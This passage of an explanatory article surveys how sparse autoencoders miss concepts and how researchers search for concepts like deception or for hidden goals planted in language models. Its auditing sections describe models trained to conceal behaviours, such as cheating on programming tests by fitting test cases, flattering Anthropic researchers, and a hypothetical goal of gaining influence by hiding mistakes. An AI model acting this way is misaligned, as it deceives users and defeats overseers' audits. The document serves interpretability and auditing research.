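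| Pooled dictionary | Seed dependence | GPT-2 small | Far fewer unstable latents | About the same |

Only the remedies for absorption were tested on the largest models in these studies, which have 8 billion parameters. The evidence for the weight penalty comes from a model with 70 million parameters, and the pooled dictionary has been tried only on GPT-2 small. Whether any of these methods would work as well on a frontier model is unknown.

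### What agreement between runs is worth

A dictionary is consistent if other runs produce the same latents, and complete if it contains all of the model's features. Even a perfectly consistent dictionary can leave out many features. For example, principal component analysis has no random seed, so it gives the same directions every time. But it can't return more directions than the activation has dimensions, so it can't separate features in superposition.

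Different runs can also learn the same wrong features. Wang and colleagues trained SAEs with ten seeds on artificial data that had 100 features. The latents of ordinary TopK SAEs had an average similarity of 0.57 with those of other runs but only 0.48 with the true features, so some of the similarity between runs must have come from shared errors. For ordered SAEs, the figures were 0.66 and 0.81, a modest rise in similarity between runs but a large one in similarity to the true features. In a second artificial experiment, modelled on one by Song and colleagues, ordering did not clearly increase the similarity between runs.

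Selecting latents because they reappear makes the problem worse for rare concepts. In the illustration with 1,000 concepts, the easy half each get a latent in 90% of runs and the hard half in 10%, so a single run contains 500 concepts. If two groups each pool many runs and keep the 500 latents that reappear most often, their dictionaries will be identical, but both will still contain only half of the concepts and will now lack all the hard ones. A pool of ten runs without this selection would contain all the easy concepts and about 325 of the hard ones.

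Selecting latents by usefulness has a similar effect. In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) repeatedly trained an SAE on Gemma 2 2B and kept the latents that mattered most for predicting the next token. After seven rounds, they had a core of 197 latents from a dictionary of about 65,000. They built the core's encoder directions into new SAEs, which agree on the core because they start with it.

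This method scores each latent by the 99th percentile of its estimated effect over a sample of tokens. A latent that fires on fewer than 1% of those tokens scores zero, however large its effect when it fires. Even the stable latents in GPT-2 fired less often than that on average, so a latent for deception probably could not enter the core.

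## How can one search for a target concept despite these gaps?

People who search for a concept usually use SAEs that somebody else trained, so they have to work around the gaps. They can search written descriptions of the latents, compare activations on texts with and without the concept, compare each latent's direction with that of a linear probe, or remove latents and measure how the model's output changes. Absorption, splitting and seed dependence affect these methods differently, so one method may find a latent that another misses.

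### One concept, three latents

Suppose a model represents deception, and someone searching for that concept has 100 texts that involve deception and 100 that don't. The dictionary has no latent for deception in general, but it has latents for three kinds of it. A fraud latent fires on 30 of the deceptive texts, a spy latent on another 30 and an adultery latent on another 20. None of them fires on any other text.

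| Latents used | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Fraud and spy | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Fraud, spy and adultery | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Someone who searched for the best single latent would find the fraud latent, or the spy latent that ties with it, with an F1 of 0.46, and might conclude that the SAE hardly represents deception. Someone who only read the texts on which the fraud latent fires might conclude that the SAE represents deception well, since every one of those texts involves deception. The SAE's latents can be used to detect 80% of the cases of deception, but only if all three are used together.

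The other 20 texts activate none of the three latents. Information about deception in those texts may be in other latents or in the reconstruction error, or the activation may not contain it.

### Searching the descriptions

Many public SAEs come with a short description of each latent, which a language model wrote after reading text on which the latent fires. One can search these descriptions for a word such as "deception" or ask a language model to pick out the relevant ones. This needs no labelled examples and is quick even with millions of latents.

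In the example, the word "deception" might not appear in any of the three descriptions, so the searcher would have to think of searching for fraud, spying and adultery. Absorption makes this harder, because the latent that absorbs a concept can look like a latent for something else. Nobody looking for "starts with S" would think of searching for "short". If there is a general latent, its description won't mention the cases that other latents have absorbed. The descriptions also apply to only one SAE, so an SAE trained with another seed needs a new set.

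Some descriptions are wrong. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined an SAE with about 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. One latent picked out examples connected with Italy almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.989. (AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The latent's description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so a search of the descriptions for "Italy" would have missed it.

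### Comparing examples with and without the concept

With labelled examples, a searcher can ignore the descriptions and look for latents that behave differently on the two sets. Kantamneni and colleagues ranked latents by the difference in average activation:

$$\left|\,\frac{1}{|T_1|}\sum_{x \in T_1} f_i(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|T_0|}\sum_{x \in T_0} f_i(x)\,\right|$$

Here $T_1$ is the set of examples with the concept and $T_0$ the set without it. The absolute value matters because the most useful latent may represent the opposite concept. In a test of whether a name belonged to a male historical figure, the best latent fired on references to women.

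The method finds any difference between the sets, related to the concept or not. Suppose the deceptive texts contain more dialogue, and a latent for quotation marks fires on 80 of them and on 45 of the 100 texts without deception. If every latent fires at strength 1, the quotation-mark latent's average activation differs by 0.35 between the sets, compared with 0.30 for the fraud latent. Its F1 is also higher, at 0.71. But if there were 900 texts without deception and it fired on the same share of them, its F1 would fall to 0.27, while the fraud latent's would stay at 0.46. A test set with equal numbers of positive and negative examples can therefore make a poor detector look good.

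A latent can separate two sets of text because of an incidental difference between them, not the target concept. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared harmful requests with harmless ones, and one of the latents that best separated them responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a latent that fired mainly on punctuation distinguished text written by people from text written by ChatGPT with an AUC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop.

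Absorption lowers the general latent's average activation on the positive examples because the latent does not activate on some of them. Splitting makes each latent's average depend on which cases the searcher collected. If only one of the 100 deceptive texts involves a forged passport, a latent for forged passports may activate only on that text. With an activation of 1 there, its average on the deceptive texts exceeds its average on the negative examples by at most 0.01, and hundreds of irrelevant latents may rank above it. It helps to group the positive examples by kind and compare each group with the negative examples.

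The searcher also has to decide which tokens to look at. Kantamneni and colleagues used the last token of each text in most of their tests, but a latent for a particular word may fire only on that word. Taking each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text would detect such a latent. In the chat model that Smith and colleagues studied, this made little difference, probably because the model gathers information about harmful intent at the marker that ends the user's turn.

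Repeating the comparison for another seed takes little compute if the SAE already exists, because the model's activations stay the same and the searcher can save them once and run each SAE on them.

### Comparing directions with a probe

One can train a linear probe on the same examples to get a direction for the concept, then rank latents by their cosine similarity to that direction, as Chanin and colleagues did for first letters.

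This ranking makes it easy to overlook latents that have absorbed the concept, such as the one for "short", whose similarity to the probe for S is only 0.12. Among 16,000 random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space, the one most similar to the probe would score about 0.08. Real decoder directions aren't random, and some unrelated latents will score higher, so the "short" latent is hard to tell apart from them.

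A better approach is to rank the active latents separately for each example by how much each contributes along the probe's direction, the quantity that Karvonen and colleagues use in their absorption score. The "short" latent then ranks high on the word "short" and doesn't appear in the ranking for words on which it is inactive.

A split concept is spread over several latents, each moderately similar to the concept's direction. For example, deception may be split into several latents, including one for fraud. If the fraud latent's direction is the sum of a deception direction and a perpendicular fraud-specific direction of the same length, its cosine similarity to the deception direction is 0.71. If the fraud-specific part is three times as long as the deception part, the similarity falls to 0.32. The relative length of the two parts may differ between runs, so a similarity cut-off that finds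 the fraud latent in one run could exclude the corresponding latent in another.

The probe may also combine several features that together predict the concept, such as snouts and fur for dogs. No latent will then match the probe closely, even in a perfect dictionary. The probe is also as prone as a comparison of averages to picking up accidental differences between the example sets.

### Removing latents

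The methods described so far find latents that correlate with the concept. Ablation tests whether the model uses them, but it requires a task whose answer depends on the concept. Chanin and colleagues studied first letters, so they could ask the model to spell. For deception, one could ask the model whether a character in a story is lying, but this tests how the model understands deception in a text, not whether the same latents play any part when the model itself deceives someone.

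Averages hide split concepts here too. Suppose removing the fraud latent lowers the score of the correct answer by 5 on the 30 of 100 deceptive texts where it fires, and has no effect on the other 70. Its average effect is 1.5, so a latent for some general aspect of the question format, with an effect of 2 on every text, would rank above it. The searcher should therefore look at the effects text by text.

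Removing a general latent changes nothing in the cases it has lost to absorption, so the searcher also has to test the latents that are active in those cases. If two of these latents each supply enough of the information, removing them one at a time doesn't work, because the model can still use the other. Removing both together would reveal their effect.

Ablation results don't carry over reliably to another seed, as Li found in image models, so each training run needs its own test. Ablation also can't test a latent that the dictionary doesn't have. To check for missing information, the searcher can replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, leaving out the error. If the model could answer a question before the replacement but can't afterward, the reconstruction has lost something the answer depends on.

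### Choosing latents that complement one another

Since a concept may need several latents, the search should look for a group. Taking the latents with the highest individual scores isn't a good way to choose one, because they may all cover the same cases. Klotz and colleagues instead choose each latent for what it adds to the others:

1. Choose the latent that best matches the labelled cases.
2. Set aside the cases on which it fires, and choose the latent that best matches the remaining ones.
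3. Continue until another latent would no longer raise the group's F1, or until the group reaches a size limit.

The group fires whenever any of its latents does. A latent with low recall does no harm, because others can cover the cases it misses, but its false alarms remain whatever else is in the group. Klotz and colleagues therefore recommend choosing latents with a score that gives precision more weight than recall:

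$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,PR}{0.25\,P + R}$$

The quotation-mark latent shows why this helps. Suppose it fires on 80% of each kind of deceptive text. If the search chooses its first latent by F1, it starts with this one and then adds the fraud, spy and adultery latents. The group covers 96 of the 100 deceptive texts but has 45 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.80. With $F_{0.5}$, the search starts with the fraud latent, which scores 0.68 against 0.67 for the quotation-mark latent. It then adds the spy and adultery latents and stops, because adding the quotation-mark latent would lower the group's F1 from 0.89 to 0.80.

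In the image models that Klotz and colleagues studied, such groups beat single latents, and most of the groups were small. When they allowed up to 20 latents per group, half of the bird attributes needed no more than five, and very few needed more than ten. How the latents were chosen mattered a lot. For a Matryoshka SAE with 2,048 latents, trained on everyday photographs, groups of up to ten complementary latents scored 0.40 after subtracting the score of an untrained SAE. The ten latents with the best individual scores scored only 0.16 as a group.

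Even the best groups did much worse on the bird photographs than linear probes trained on the same image representations, so the SAEs had failed to isolate much of the information in those representations. The failure was particularly clear for purple underparts, since none of the four photographs that most strongly activated the matching group showed a bird with them. Klotz and colleagues attribute this to how few of the training photographs showed such birds. That SAE had only 256 latents, so a wider one might have done better, but no way of combining latents can recover a concept that the dictionary leaves out.

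### Is a probe enough?

Someone with enough labelled examples to search this way could use the linear probe itself as the detector. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAEs add anything. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. Their baseline was to try five ordinary methods on the activations and keep the one that did best on validation data. They then added classifiers trained on 16 or 128 SAE latents to the methods tried.

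With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would have chosen an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on new data would have fallen slightly. Adding SAEs also brought no improvement when examples were few or positives and negatives were unevenly mixed, although these conditions might have favoured them. When some labels were wrong, an SAE classifier did no better than an ordinary linear probe.

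Part of the earlier optimism about SAE classifiers may have come from weak comparisons. On 60 of the datasets, SAE classifiers that used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text beat the ordinary methods 19.6% of the time, but those methods used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues also let the ordinary methods use the whole text, the SAE classifiers won only 8.7% of the time.

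A latent for mentions of living rooms detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations of the same texts, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the latent didn't fire on the French phrase at all. It also responded less in all the other languages tested. Someone searching for the concept who tested the latent only in English would have thought it covered the concept.

The DeepMind experiment concerned harmful intent, a concept closer to deception. Smith and colleagues wanted to detect it in requests to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised by jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They also included harmless requests that look harmful, such as one asking how many words a dangerous-sounding text contains. They tested whether the detectors generalised to new datasets with jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training.

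Linear probes were almost perfect, with an AUC above 0.99 even on the unfamiliar data. No single SAE latent could fit even the training examples. About 20 latents together could, and also did well on new examples of the same kind, but were distinctly worse on the unfamiliar data. Smith and colleagues then trained the SAEs further on chat conversations, which closed only about half of the gap. They add that researchers at Apollo Research compared the two methods on deceptive behaviour and also found that linear probes did better.

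Smith and colleagues think the latents may have done worse because the SAEs failed to learn the concept, or because the model has no single feature for harmful intent and the probe combines many features. One of their results points to a loss in the SAE. When they trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, its AUC fell by 0.048 on the unfamiliar data but by less than 0.002 on familiar data. The reconstruction therefore lacked information that helped the probe generalise, and a test on familiar data alone would hardly have revealed this.

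These results contributed to the DeepMind team's decision to give SAE research a lower priority. The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that such experiments don't measure how well an SAE breaks activations down. He argued that even with a perfect dictionary, a classifier restricted to a few latents might generalise no better than an ordinary probe. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a large gap still suggests the SAEs haven't found the right concepts, and that harmful intent is the sort of thing a useful tool should detect.

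The activations contained the information needed to detect harmful intent, but no latent provided it. Marks's point is fair regarding the SAE's general quality, but it doesn't change this problem for someone searching for a usable latent.

Marks sees more promise for SAEs in cases where nobody can collect the right labels. For example, a model might tell a person what it believes or what the person believes, and the answers are the same whenever the person is right. Training a probe on such answers doesn't determine which of the two it learns. With an SAE, a person could read the latents and discard those that seem to track the wrong thing. In one experiment, Marks and others removed gender information from a classifier of people's professions without using any gender labels. Deleting gendered words from the text was later found to work well too, so the task was easier than it had seemed.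 Another commenter doubted that the problem would arise often if researchers put as much effort into collecting labels as into interpretability.

### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs do poorly on tasks where the researcher names the concept in advance, but well on tasks where the goal is to discover unknown concepts. In one of their examples, researchers studying which news headlines attract readers trained an SAE on representations of headlines, selected the latents that predicted engagement and had a language model describe them. This gave more useful hypotheses than several other methods, including asking a language model directly.

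Gaps in a latent do less harm when researchers use it to generate hypotheses. Suppose a latent for protests misses half of the headlines about protests. Researchers can still use it to form the hypothesis that protests attract readers, then label all the headlines themselves to check. If they used the same latent as a detector, they would miss half of the cases. However, they would not find a concept that has no latent at all with this method.

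Peng and colleagues don't claim that SAEs are useless for known concepts. They mention more recent work with better results, for instance in steering a model's output once researchers choose the right latents. They also acknowledge that others may consider tasks with known concepts more important.

The auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025 fits their distinction. Teams used an SAE to search for an objective that the organisers had planted in a language model. The teams didn't know the objective, so this was discovery. But Marks later noted that semantic search, which finds text by meaning instead of exact wording, had proved a good alternative. The game is therefore evidence that an SAE can help to find something unknown, but weaker evidence that an SAE was necessary. Semantic search of the training data requires access to that data, which outside auditors often don't have.

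SAEs are less promising when the searcher names the concept at the start, as in a search for deception. But the searcher doesn't know in advance which kinds of deception the model distinguishes, and an SAE may be good at suggesting them. Someone who finds latents for fraud, spies and adultery can collect more examples of each kind and use them to train a better probe.

### A procedure for the search

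The following order puts the cheap steps and the yardstick first:

1. **Define the concept and collect examples.** List the kinds of case that count and the near misses that don't, such as jokes and honest mistakes in a search for deception. Include different styles and languages, make the positive and negative examples as similar as possible in length and format, and keep some of each kind for testing.

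2. **Train a linear probe at several layers.** If it works on the test examples, the activations contain the information, and the probe's recall is a standard for the latents to meet. Without reliable labels, a language model can provide rough ones.

3. **Gather several SAEs for the same layer.** Use at least one narrow and one wide dictionary, more than one L0, and several seeds for each if possible. Include a Matryoshka SAE, since absorption is usually lower in these. For public SAEs, check that the seeds really differ.

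4. **Collect candidates from each SAE by every available method.** Search the descriptions for each kind of case as well as for the concept's name. Compare average activations separately for each kind, and note which latents supply the probe's direction on individual examples. If some task depends on the concept, test the candidates by ablation.

5. **Build a group of latents in each SAE.** Choose latents that complement one another, giving more weight to precision. Read the text on which each one fires and drop any that respond to something incidental. In two of three tests by Kantamneni and colleagues, a classifier that kept only the latent with the most relevant description, out of eight, did better on unfamiliar data, with gains in AUC of 0.024 and 0.052. Then measure the group's recall on the test examples, because a large dictionary always contains some latents that match the training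 examples by chance.

6. **Examine the cases that the group misses.** Start with those that the probe detects. If one specific latent supplies most of the probe's direction, it has probably absorbed the concept, and if several do, the concept may have split further. Add these latents to the group if they don't cause many false alarms. If the latents together supply little of the direction, look for it in the reconstruction error.

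7. **Check the labels of the remaining misses.** Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that fired on ungrammatical sentences but often disagreed with the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. They had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority disagreed with 25% of the labels. On the sentences where the labels appeared to be wrong, the single latent was more accurate than a linear probe trained on those labels.

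8. **Report recall for each kind of case and each SAE.** In the example with three latents, the report would list the fraud, spy and adultery latents, give their combined recall of 80%, and describe the 20 texts that none of them detected. It would also say whether the probe detected those texts and how much the results varied between seeds.

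## What does a search that finds nothing show?

Someone can follow all eight steps and still find no latent for the target concept. If a linear probe detected the concept on the test examples, the empty search is a finding about the dictionary, because the activations contain the information. Without a working probe, the model may not represent the concept at all. How strongly the empty search supports that possibility depends on the search sensitivity, which is the chance that the search finds the concept when the model does represent it.

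### Updating on an empty result

Let $\pi$ be the probability, before the search, that the model represents the concept, and let $s$ be the sensitivity. If the search never gives a false alarm, Bayes' rule gives the probability after an empty search:

$$P(\text{represented} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s) + (1-\pi)}$$

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models represent the concept, so the prior probability is 10%. A search with a sensitivity of 0.8 misses the concept in 20 of those 100 models and finds nothing in the other 900. Of the 920 models where the search finds nothing, 20 therefore represent the concept, or 2.2%. With a sensitivity of 0.3, the search misses the concept in 70 models, so the figure is 70 of 970, or 7.2%, which is not far below the prior of 10%.

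How to interpret an empty search also depends on the prior probability that the model represents the concept. A large language model trained on novels and news almost certainly represents deception in some form. If the prior is 99% and the search has a sensitivity of 0.8, finding nothing lowers the probability that the model represents deception only to 95%, so the search most likely missed it.

False alarms weaken the evidence further. Suppose a searcher reports a latent for half of the concepts that a model doesn't represent, perhaps because they accept anything vaguely related. The search then finds nothing in only 450 of the 900 models that lack the concept. With a sensitivity of 0.8, the probability that a model represents the concept after an empty result is $20/470$, or 4.3%.

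Sensitivity depends on the search as well as the dictionary. The dictionary must contain suitable latents, the searcher's texts must activate them, and the searcher must recognise what they represent. If each condition is met 80% of the time, given that the previous ones are, the sensitivity is $0.8^3$, or about 0.51.

### When more training runs help

Repeating the search with new seeds helps if the concept was missing by chance. It doesn't help if something about the training keeps the concept out of every run. Suppose a concept is systematically missing with probability $u$ and otherwise appears in each run with probability $p$, independently of the other runs. The chance that at least one of $n$ runs contains it is

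$$(1-u)\big(1-(1-p)^n\big).$$

The table uses $u = 0.2$ and $p = 0.5$, again as an illustration, and assumes that the searcher finds the concept whenever a run contains it. The last column mistakenly treats every miss as random. It applies the 40% success rate of a single run to each new run, as if the runs were independent.

| Runs | Sensitivity | Probability after an empty search (prior 10%) | Same, if all misses were random |
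|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 0.60 | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 0.775 | 2.4% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 0.799 | 2.2% | 0.07% |

The sensitivity never exceeds 0.80, however many runs the searcher adds. After ten runs, someone who treats all misses as random will underestimate the chance of having missed a concept the model represents by a factor of about 30. If the model does represent the concept and five runs have missed it, there is an 89% chance that the absence is systematic, and a sixth run has less than a 6% chance of finding it.

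A single value of $p$ is also too simple, because *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found that some latents reappear in nearly every run and others almost never do. In the earlier illustration, easy concepts appear in 90% of runs and hard ones in 10%. The average $p$ is still 0.5, but five runs would give a sensitivity of only 0.56 instead of 0.775, because they would often miss the hard concepts.

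Of the three causes of a missing concept, only seed dependence is random by definition. Absorption is mostly systematic, because it lowers the training loss in every run. It is also partly random, because some of the specific latents differ between runs, and so do the cases where the general latent fails to fire. Extra seeds may recover some of those cases, but probably not the common ones, which get their own specific latents in every run.

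The seed can also affect where an SAE splits a concept, but whether it splits the concept at all depends largely on width and L0, which the searcher can vary but a new seed leaves unchanged. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* predicts that a general feature that disappears as a dictionary grows will return in a still larger one. In SAEs for two text-embedding models, recovery of three hierarchies (word prefixes, places and species) was best at one of the two largest widths, about 65,000 or 131,000 latents. In some cases, recovery of the parent fell and then rose as width increased.

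The theory is more hopeful than the experimental results, in which absorption increased with width. But the theory allows every dictionary it compares the same number of active latents, enough to represent every feature in a text. This removes much of the benefit of absorption, which is that it uses fewer active latents. Increasing the width while keeping L0 very low may therefore not recover the parent feature.

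Rarity is another systematic cause, and a new seed doesn't fix it. According to the same theory, a growing dictionary recovers features roughly in order of how common they are in the SAE's training data. Training on different text can change that order. SAEs trained on five kinds of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features from one kind to another, so new text can add features that a new seed would not.

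### Testing the search on known concepts

To estimate sensitivity, one can run the same search on concepts that the model certainly represents, known as positive controls. If the search finds 20 of 20, the sensitivity may still be below 1. The usual 95% lower bound is the value at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time:

$$s^{20} = 0.05, \qquad s = 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.86$$

If the prior probability that the concept is present is 10% and the search has a sensitivity of 0.86, an empty search reduces that probability to 1.5%. If the search finds 18 of 20 controls, the lower bound on its sensitivity falls to about 0.72. A lower bound of 0.95 requires 59 controls with no misses.

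The bound applies to the target concept only if the target resembles the controls. Twenty large countries would be poor controls for a concept that occurs once in ten million tokens. The controls should be about as common in the SAE's training text as the target. They should also be about as general, since a concept with many common special cases is more prone to absorption, and have the same kind and number of labelled examples.

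Picking control concepts for which somebody has already seen a latent guarantees success, so it is better to choose them by what the model can do, as Templeton and colleagues did with the London boroughs. They found latents for about 60% of the boroughs. At that sensitivity, a search that finds nothing would only reduce the probability that the model has a concept from 10% to 4.3%. The searcher also shouldn't know which concepts are controls, because people search harder when they know there is something to find.

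A control can also pass for the wrong reason. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with the encoder or decoder held at or near its random starting values. On a test of how well a few latents classify texts, these SAEs scored 0.69, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. They also did about as well on tests of interpretability and of editing the model's knowledge. If a search counts a concept as found whenever some latents classify its examples well, it may therefore "find" many controls in an SAE that has learned little. Running the search on one of these constrained SAEs too would show how many of the successes depend on what the original SAE learned.

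### Recovery when every feature is known

In artificial data, every feature can serve as a positive control. Korznikov and colleagues created 3,200 features with random directions in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active in each input. They trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, both matching the data. A feature counted as recovered if some decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

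When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about two thirds of the variance. The researchers then made the frequencies uneven, as in real text, ranging from about one input in 16 to one in 300,000. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%. All four explained about 71% of the variance, so this measure did not distinguish TopK from the others.

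The chance of recovery was high for common features and close to zero for rare ones, so the 43% is a poor estimate of sensitivity for any particular concept. More seeds would probably not help recover the rare ones. The setting was harsh, however, with 20 active features in only 100 dimensions. A language model has thousands of dimensions, so its active features probably interfere with one another less.

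*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger and more realistic test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Many of the features form hierarchies, some are correlated, and about 34 are active at a time. The SAEs have 4,096 latents, because a real SAE probably has fewer latents than its model has features. The best SAE design, Matryoshka, reached an average F1 of about 0.88, while linear probes trained on the 4,096 most common features reached 0.974.

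The F1 of 0.88 is an average over latents, each scored on the feature it matches best, so it doesn't measure how likely a searcher is to find a latent for a given concept. With 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, at least three quarters of the features can't have a latent of their own. The benchmark also contains no very rare features, since the lowest frequency is about one input in 2,000.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard the benchmark as a best case, because every feature is a direction, as SAEs assume. They conclude that an SAE which fails there is unlikely to work on a real model. That seems right for comparing SAE designs, but it is less clear that the scores carry over to language models, because nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they are correlated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also acknowledge that real networks may have properties they haven't thought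 to include.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, recovered nearly all of 4,096 features in 128 dimensions with a training method that divides latents into groups and adjusts their biases so that each group fires at a chosen frequency. But each input was the sum of just three features drawn at random, so all features were about equally common. Korznikov and colleagues found that an ordinary TopK SAE also did almost perfectly under that condition, so the result doesn't settle what happens to rare features.

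### Planting a goal and looking for it

Another way to measure sensitivity is to train a known behaviour into a real model and then search for it. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) gave versions of Mistral 7B three odd objectives: promoting a fictional brand of mousse, defending Ptolemy's astronomy, and advocating the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They ranked the latents of several dictionaries by how much more active each was on transcripts showing the objective than on control transcripts.

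In a standard SAE with 4,096 latents, the first latent related to the objective ranked 12th on average. In a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for two models together, it ranked 9th. With Wu and Che's method, such a latent ranked first every time. The method uses a dictionary trained on four other models to predict as much of the target model's activations as possible, then trains a small SAE on what is left. This removes most of what the models have in common, so less remains to compete with the planted objective.

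Wu and Che emphasise that only their method ranked the objective first. For estimating sensitivity, it matters more that anyone who read the top 20 or so latents would usually have found the objective with any of the three methods. Their method may also have benefited from its training text. In the mousse experiment, more than half of the tokens used to train the small SAE came from transcripts about the brand, so the objective was common in that text.

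The success rate is also based on only three objectives, and the formula for positive controls gives a lower bound of 0.37 for three successes out of three. And the ranking relied on transcripts that the experimenters knew would show the objective.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it seldom admits to. An AI agent then investigated each model without being told the behaviour and made ten guesses. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and access to SAE latents made little difference overall.

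The SAE made a large difference in one case. For a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs without the SAE and 8 of 16 with it, because latents about regulation and criticism of government gave it ideas for questions. In another case, the search failed even though the SAE showed relevant latents. A model was cheating on programming tasks by writing answers that fitted only the test cases, and the SAE showed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and didn't identify the behaviour.

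A third model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Neither the SAE nor any other tool that examines the model's internals helped find this behaviour. The SAE tool used 50 general prompts, and a latent for favouring Anthropic researchers would have been unlikely to fire on those prompts. The agent found the behaviour in most runs when it could make the model write the user's side of a conversation, because the model then wrote users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

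These results cover one kind of search. The SAE was trained on the original Llama model, so it could not have learned a latent for a planted behaviour and could reveal it only through latents for existing concepts. The agent also had to make ten guesses every time, so its success rate doesn't show how often it would report a hidden behaviour in a model that had none.

### Why a hidden goal is a hard target

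A hidden goal is one that a model pursues without revealing it, such as steering users toward one company's products. The searcher usually has no labelled cases, since nobody can collect examples of a goal that nobody has noticed, and so can't train a probe or compare examples. Positive controls are also hard to choose, because the searcher doesn't know how common or general the goal is.

The goal may also be rare in the SAE's training text. If a model pursues the goal only while acting as an assistant, the goal may hardly ever be active on web pages, and the SAE may have no latent for it, whatever the random seed. Training SAEs on transcripts of the model acting as an assistant should help, unless the goal needs a trigger that the transcripts don't contain.

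A goal that is active more often may instead be absorbed. A general aim such as gaining influence would be active whenever the model flatters a user, hides a mistake or argues for more access. If each of these behaviors has its own latent, those latents can also carry the general aim's direction. A goal equally active on every training token wouldn't need a latent at all, because the decoder bias could supply its direction without reducing sparsity.

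There is, however, a good argument that a hidden goal is easier to find than a rare fact. A goal that drives behaviour has to affect many of the model's outputs, so it should have a strong representation, and an SAE that left it out would reconstruct the activations badly. The latents that matter most for reconstruction and prediction are also mostly stable across random seeds. On this view, a goal too weak for an SAE to capture would also be too weak to affect behaviour much.

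Experiments with planted behaviours give this view some support. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared models' activations before and after training on a narrow subject. An AI agent given the differences identified the subject much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. Wu and Che could also use the trace to control the behaviour. When they suppressed six directions from their small SAE during generation, the models stopped expressing the planted objectives, and responses to control prompts didn't change.

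But these traces come from short, narrow training, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours which emerge more diffusely may be harder to find. Comparing activations also requires a copy of the model from before it acquired the goal, which may not exist if the goal developed gradually during the original training. Wu and Che's method has a similar limit, because a goal that all the reference models share would not stand out in the remainder.

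A concept can leave a strong trace in the activations and still have no latent in the SAE, as Smith and colleagues found for harmful intent. The argument also doesn't cover a goal that is rarely active, because the SAE minimises a loss averaged over all tokens.

A better test would plant goals as part of models' ordinary training, vary how general the goals are and how often they are active, and include some models with no planted goal. Investigators would then search every model without knowing which ones had planted goals. None of these studies did this, so we can't take a sensitivity from them to use in Bayes' rule for a goal that a model developed by itself.
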